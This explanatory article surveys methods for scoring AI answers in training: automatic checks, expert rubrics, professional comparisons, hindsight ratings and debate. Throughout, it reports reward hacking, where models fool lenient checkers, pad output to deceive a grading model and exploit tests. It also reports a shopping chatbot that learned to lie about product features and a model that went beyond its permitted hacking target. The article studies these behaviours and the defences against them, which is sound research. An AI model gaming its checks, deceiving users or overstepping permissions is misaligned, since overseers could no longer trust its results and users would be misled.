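A verifiable reward is a training score that comes from an automatic check, such as a unit test or a known numerical answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) writes it as

reward = match(*y*, *ŷ*)

where *y* is the known correct answer and *ŷ* is the model's. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The model attempts each question several times, a program marks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. A charming explanation earns nothing extra. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits this kind of training with the recent progress of models that reason before answering.

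The method works best for mathematics and programming. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) also lists tasks such as counting objects and reading the text in a picture, but notes that the method always needs a known correct answer. Developers could therefore use it for questions about treaty dates, but not for writing travel posts about Hawaii.

The check also has to test what the developer wants, and models are good at finding gaps in it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes checkers that run only the tests the model can see, and others that accept printed text as proof that a program works. A model can pass either kind without writing the required function. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, reports a case from actual training in which a language model did part of the checking. The agent learned to fill its output with increasingly complex code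 until the checking model passed wrong answers. Adding a check on the output's style stopped this in later experiments.

Gaps in a check do the most damage on problems that are too hard for the model. If one attempt in 100 cheats the check and 30 others solve the problem honestly, training reinforces 31 attempts, only one of which is a cheat. If none of the others succeeds, training reinforces only the cheat. Consistent with this, Zhong and colleagues (2026), cited in *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), found that coding agents often exploit the tests when their task is impossible.

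A check that is too lenient therefore rewards the model for mistakes, while one that is too strict rejects some good answers but passes only correct ones. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* measured the difference by training small models with deliberately damaged checkers. As the checker's error grew, the harm rose 2.3 times as steeply when the checker was too lenient as when it was too strict. The experiment used one narrow task and one training method, so the ratio may not hold elsewhere.

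Developers can reduce the problem by trying to fool a checker before they use it in training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* does this with deliberately faulty answers, and *Gaia2* tests its checker on altered versions of correct solutions. Models may also become less inclined to cheat. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test in which a model faces a hard or impossible hacking task. In 48% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its public safeguards, went beyond the target it had permission to attack. GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI ran this test on its own models, and it covers only one kind of overreach.

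A check still depends on human approval, because someone has to write it and decide that passing it is good enough. A programmer chooses the unit tests, and a benchmark's designer chooses how much to deduct for a wrong guess. Maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the code changes that passed SWE-bench's tests, so even code that passes without gaming the tests may be worth little to the people who have to use it.

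### Physicians' criteria

Experts can agree on what a good answer should contain even when no single answer is right. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, consists of health conversations, each with its own rubric, a list of marking criteria written by physicians. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for harmful or false advice. An answer's score is its total points divided by the sum of the positive points available.

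A rubric for the headache question might look like this, with invented criteria and points:

| Criterion | Points | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to get emergency help now | +10 | Yes | No |
| Names bleeding around the brain as a possible cause | +5 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains why the sudden onset matters | +3 | No | No |
| Uses words she can understand | +2 | Yes | Yes |
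| Says she can wait until morning | −10 | No | Yes |

The positive points total 20. The short answer scores (10 + 5 + 2)/20, or 85%. The long one scores (5 + 2 − 10)/20, or −15%, although it could score almost 97% on a simple count of true claims. The rubric works better here because a doctor decided in advance that one sentence mattered more than all the advice about water and dark rooms.

Published accounts differ on what happens to a negative score. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* raises it to zero straight away, so an answer that could kill someone scores no lower than a useless one. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) leaves the score negative and limits only the average over all conversations. If a model also scored 85% on a second conversation, its average would be 42.5% under the first rule and 35% under the second.

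Under either rule, points for good advice can also outweigh the penalty for bad advice. In a rubric with 100 positive points, an answer could earn 70 for other advice, lose 10 for telling her to wait, and still score 60%. Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark, is stricter. A submission with a material factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero on its main measure, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

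The best models still score well below full marks on medical rubrics. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 63.4% for GPT-6 Astra on HealthBench Professional, a related test, compared with 60.9% for Claude Fable 5 and 52.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI adjusted these scores for length, which is sensible because a longer answer has more chances to meet a positive criterion, just as it has more chances to impress a voter.

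### Training on rubrics

Developers can also use a rubric's score as a training reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* treats the automatic check as the simplest case, a rubric with one criterion and a weight of one. With more criteria, developers can use the same training method for medical advice or open-ended questions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports that combining automatic checks for closed problems with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone. Some researchers also use rubrics in mathematics, to penalise bad reasoning that happens to reach the right number.

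Training requires far more judgments than physicians could give, so a language model usually decides whether an answer meets each criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a weaker grader, which agreed with the majority of a reference panel 76–82% of the time, with a stronger one that agreed 92% of the time. With the weaker grader, the model's score rose sharply during training, while the panel's assessment of its answers improved much less and then levelled off. In medicine, the panel would not have given about 39% of the credit that the weaker grader gave at first, and that share rose by about 25 percentage points during training. Models of three sizes all showed this pattern. The stronger grader reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

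So a rubric can fail even if the physicians wrote every criterion well. They may also have left something out, and no medical fact determines that an answer should lose 10 points for reassurance about a bleed and gain 3 for a clear explanation. The regress objection that experts need judges too applies to these weights, though another doctor can at least read them and object.

Users, not only professionals, can write the rubrics, as they did for OpenAI's *LifeVal*, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as finding childcare and doing government paperwork. Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* reports that about 100 users described tasks and wrote rubrics for them, and had to show that they knew what a right answer looked like. Someone who proposed a financial planning task, for instance, was expected to have worked with a financial adviser for several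 years. These users set the standard before seeing an answer, so a persuasive answer can't lead them to lower it. GPT-6 Astra scored 80% overall, and GPT-5.2, from the previous December, scored 49.3%.

### Professionals comparing finished work

Some work is hard to judge against a list of criteria. A sales presentation may meet every criterion and still be one that no manager would show to a client. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, therefore kept the preference vote but recruited experienced professionals as the voters. They had an average of 14 years' experience and came from 44 occupations, including nursing supervisors, lawyers and film editors.

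The professionals wrote 1,320 tasks based on work they had done, and each task took an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of these tasks, other people in the same occupation received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, at least one by a person and one by a model. They ranked the work and explained their ranking, and each comparison took over an hour. Each model did every task three times, and three people graded each attempt.

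At launch, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its work at least as good as the human expert's. The figures have since risen a great deal. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, from April 2026, gives the latest scores with figures for several companies:

| Model | Wins or ties against human professionals |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

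Later reports compare models without giving their individual scores. GPT-5.6 did better overall than GPT-5.5. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, an internal successor to GDPval with longer assignments.

A score of 84.9% includes ties, and the human's version may also contain mistakes, so the score doesn't mean that 84.9% of the work was correct. Professionals also respond to appearance. GPT-5 had few accuracy errors but lost mainly because of its formatting, and over half of its PDF files contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the squares with better instructions, which also told the model to check its work and layouts, and its win rate rose by five points. Judging appearance isn't necessarily a bias, since a client would care about the black squares too, but the single verdict combines appearance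 and accuracy, as an Arena vote does.

The professionals agreed with each other 71% of the time. If one piece of work in each pair were truly better, and the graders made independent mistakes, this would mean each grader recognised the better work about 82% of the time (0.824² + 0.176² = 0.71). That accuracy is good but far from perfect, and graders who share a profession's habits won't make fully independent mistakes. The comparison also wasn't fully blind, because some of Grok's answers included its name. OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, but the company doesn't recommend it as a full substitute for them.

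The tasks also come with everything the worker needs to know. OpenAI acknowledges that the test leaves out cases where a model must build up context or improve its work over several drafts. Missing context was also one of the problems in the British medical trial.

OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, from December 2026, grouped GDPval's tasks into 19 departments, such as engineering and marketing, and compared score gains with model use in each. In departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval, business users tended to shift more of their requests to OpenAI's most capable models. The correlation was 0.34, but with only 19 departments, the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.7, so this is weak evidence that GDPval gains match what users choose.

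High scores on GDPval also don't mean that models can do most valuable work. The best model scores just 12% on a rival benchmark from the analyst firm SemiAnalysis that concentrates on fields such as chip design and quantitative trading. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) call it a mistake to choose tasks by their share of the economy. The two benchmarks' percentages measure different things, but a reader who saw only one would get a very different idea of what AI can do from a reader who saw only the other.

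### Asking again after the purchase

All these methods judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked what would happen if the judge saw the consequences first. Arena's Agent Mode already makes limited use of this idea by counting what users do next, but Liang and colleagues also trained models with it.

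In their main experiment, a chatbot helped someone shop. The buyer wanted, say, a television with 8K resolution, and had three options whose features only the chatbot could see. Liang and colleagues gave each purchase a score for how well it served the buyer:

- If the buyer bought nothing, the score was 0.
- If the product lacked the required feature, it was −1.
- If the product had the feature, the score was the lowest price of a suitable option divided by the price the buyer paid.

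Someone who pays $1,000 when a suitable set costs $800 therefore scores 0.8. Liang and colleagues trained one version of the chatbot on ratings given at the end of the conversation. They trained the other on ratings given after a simulation revealed whether the product had the feature. A larger language model played the buyer, predicted the outcome and gave the ratings in both cases.

As the first chatbot trained, its satisfaction ratings rose and its buyers' scores fell below zero. It had learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none did. The second one told buyers the truth. Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of training with 200 real people, who rated the chatbot once after deciding and again after learning what they had bought:

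| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediately after the conversation, people liked the two chatbots about equally. Votes collected at that moment would have rated them about the same, even though one chatbot was leading most buyers into purchases they regretted.

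The method works because a chatbot can change what a buyer expects but not the product the buyer receives. The simulated outcome must also be independent of the chatbot's claims, or the chatbot could learn to influence it. This was easy in the shopping experiment because a table listed each product's features. The table is in effect an answer key, so the experiment shows the value of delaying the rating until someone has checked it. Simulating headaches would require a lot of medical knowledge, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of consequences would need more elaborate simulations.

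The second rating still depends on human approval, and people can misjudge an outcome as well as an answer. People who bought nothing received no new information, so they never found out whether they had missed a good offer. People may also rate good advice poorly in hindsight. Suppose one in ten people with a headache like the woman's has a bleed. If the chatbot sends all ten to hospital, the nine without a bleed may resent the wasted night and rate the advice 2 out of 5, while the tenth rates it 5, for an average of 2.3. If it tells all ten to wait, the nine wake up well and rate the advice 5. Even if the tenth person's family rates it 1, the average is 4.6.

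A five-point scale can't express how much worse a death is than a wasted night. A developer would have to assign the outcomes values that reflect the difference, which again means asking people or doctors what matters.

### Helping the judge with objections

In debate, a method Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems defend opposing answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one against an equally capable opponent. For the headache question, the opponent could point to the stiff neck that the long answer ignored.

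The newest experiment with people supports this, within limits. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked members of the public to choose between two statements about little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic airliners. They then read three rounds of argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The debates raised the participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer and took questions, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

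These readers were still wrong on more than four questions in ten, when guessing would have been right half the time. They also started from a lower accuracy than the group with one adviser, so they had more room to improve. Combining several people's verdicts by weighted voting worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among judges was riskier because, when a panel's members were alike, those in the minority abandoned correct verdicts more often than wrong ones.

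Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall may be chance. Both models were far more accurate than the human participants before reading the debates, so they had less room to improve. Another study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), used disputed claims about COVID-19. After debates, human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and AI judges that imitated particular kinds of people were right 78.5% of the time.

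Earlier studies also disagreed with one another. The review by Carro and colleagues reports that short debates about a text didn't help judges in the first experiments, but later ones did when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Without that advantage, debate hasn't consistently beaten asking the judge directly. Advice from a single adviser can make judges less accurate than having no adviser. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which judges became less accurate with stronger advisers because they agreed with them more, whether or not the advisers were right.

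### Training against a critic

If debate makes a judge harder to fool, it might also prevent some of the harm from training for approval. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family on competition mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, the same model also acted as a critic and attacked the solution before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times, and if six votes went to the solution, the solver earned a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

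Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy held up. The model's best accuracy was 72.6% without the critic and 74.7% with it. A model trained on the real answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key. The sustained accuracy matters more than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

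The critic could also cheat by exploiting the judge's preference for length. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which also cut off explanations that might have helped. They expect such exploitation to be usual unless developers restrict the players. Mathematics was also a convenient choice because the researchers could check who was right, which nobody could do in the subjects where debate would be most useful.

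Critiques can help experts too. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at the AAAI-26 AI conference in which people credited AI reviews with catching technical errors that human reviewers had missed, but also complained that the reviews nitpicked and misread papers. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) adds that a detailed critique influences which problems the human supervisor looks at. A reader who checks every objection in a long critique may still miss a problem it left out.

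A debate verdict is better evidence than ordinary approval because the judge has heard the other side. But it is still a form of approval, since the winner is whichever answer the judge finds more convincing.

### Choosing a method

The methods fail in different places, so the choice depends largely on what the developer knows and how long a decision can wait. The entries here are rough:

| Method | Cost | Coverage | Delay | Ease of exploitation |
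|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | Low once someone has written it | Mathematics, code, known facts | Seconds or minutes | Easy if the check has a gap |
| Expert rubric | High to write, low to apply with an AI grader | Subjects where experts can say what matters | Seconds after the rubric exists | Easy with a weak grader, harder with a good one |
| Professionals' comparison | Very high, over an hour per verdict | Self-contained office work | Days or weeks | Harder, though polish can hide errors |
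| Delayed judgment | High with real outcomes, lower in simulation | Decisions with visible results | Days to years, or seconds in simulation | Hard if the answer can't affect the reported outcome |
| Assisted judgment | Low with AI judges, higher with people | Disputed claims with arguments a judge can follow | Minutes | Moderate, since critics can also mislead |

An automatic check suits a sum or a sorting program, ideally with some hidden tests and a person who reads a sample of what passes. For medical advice, where experts agree about the serious mistakes, a rubric can deduct more points for telling a woman with a possible bleed to wait than a warm tone can earn. Comparison by professionals suits reports and designs whose quality is easier to recognise than to define. Shopping advice and business forecasts can be judged later by their results. Debate is most useful when a judge can understand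 an objection but lacks the knowledge to find it.

Developers can also combine these methods. For example, they could train a medical chatbot on rubrics, have a critic look for flaws in its answers, ask neurologists to compare a few hundred of them, and follow up with some patients later.

All five methods fail on some questions, such as whether a patient should prefer a risky operation to living with mild symptoms. If a chatbot advises someone to leave a partner, a follow-up a year later shows only what happened after the choice the person made. If an AI system knows far more than anyone who could write a check or judge a debate, people may have no reliable way to tell when it is wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments with four kinds of oversight, including debate, in which oversight succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

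The five methods also judge answers one at a time, so they miss repetition across answers. If millions of people ask for a metaphor about time and most of them get a river, each answer may be good on its own and pass any check, rubric or panel.
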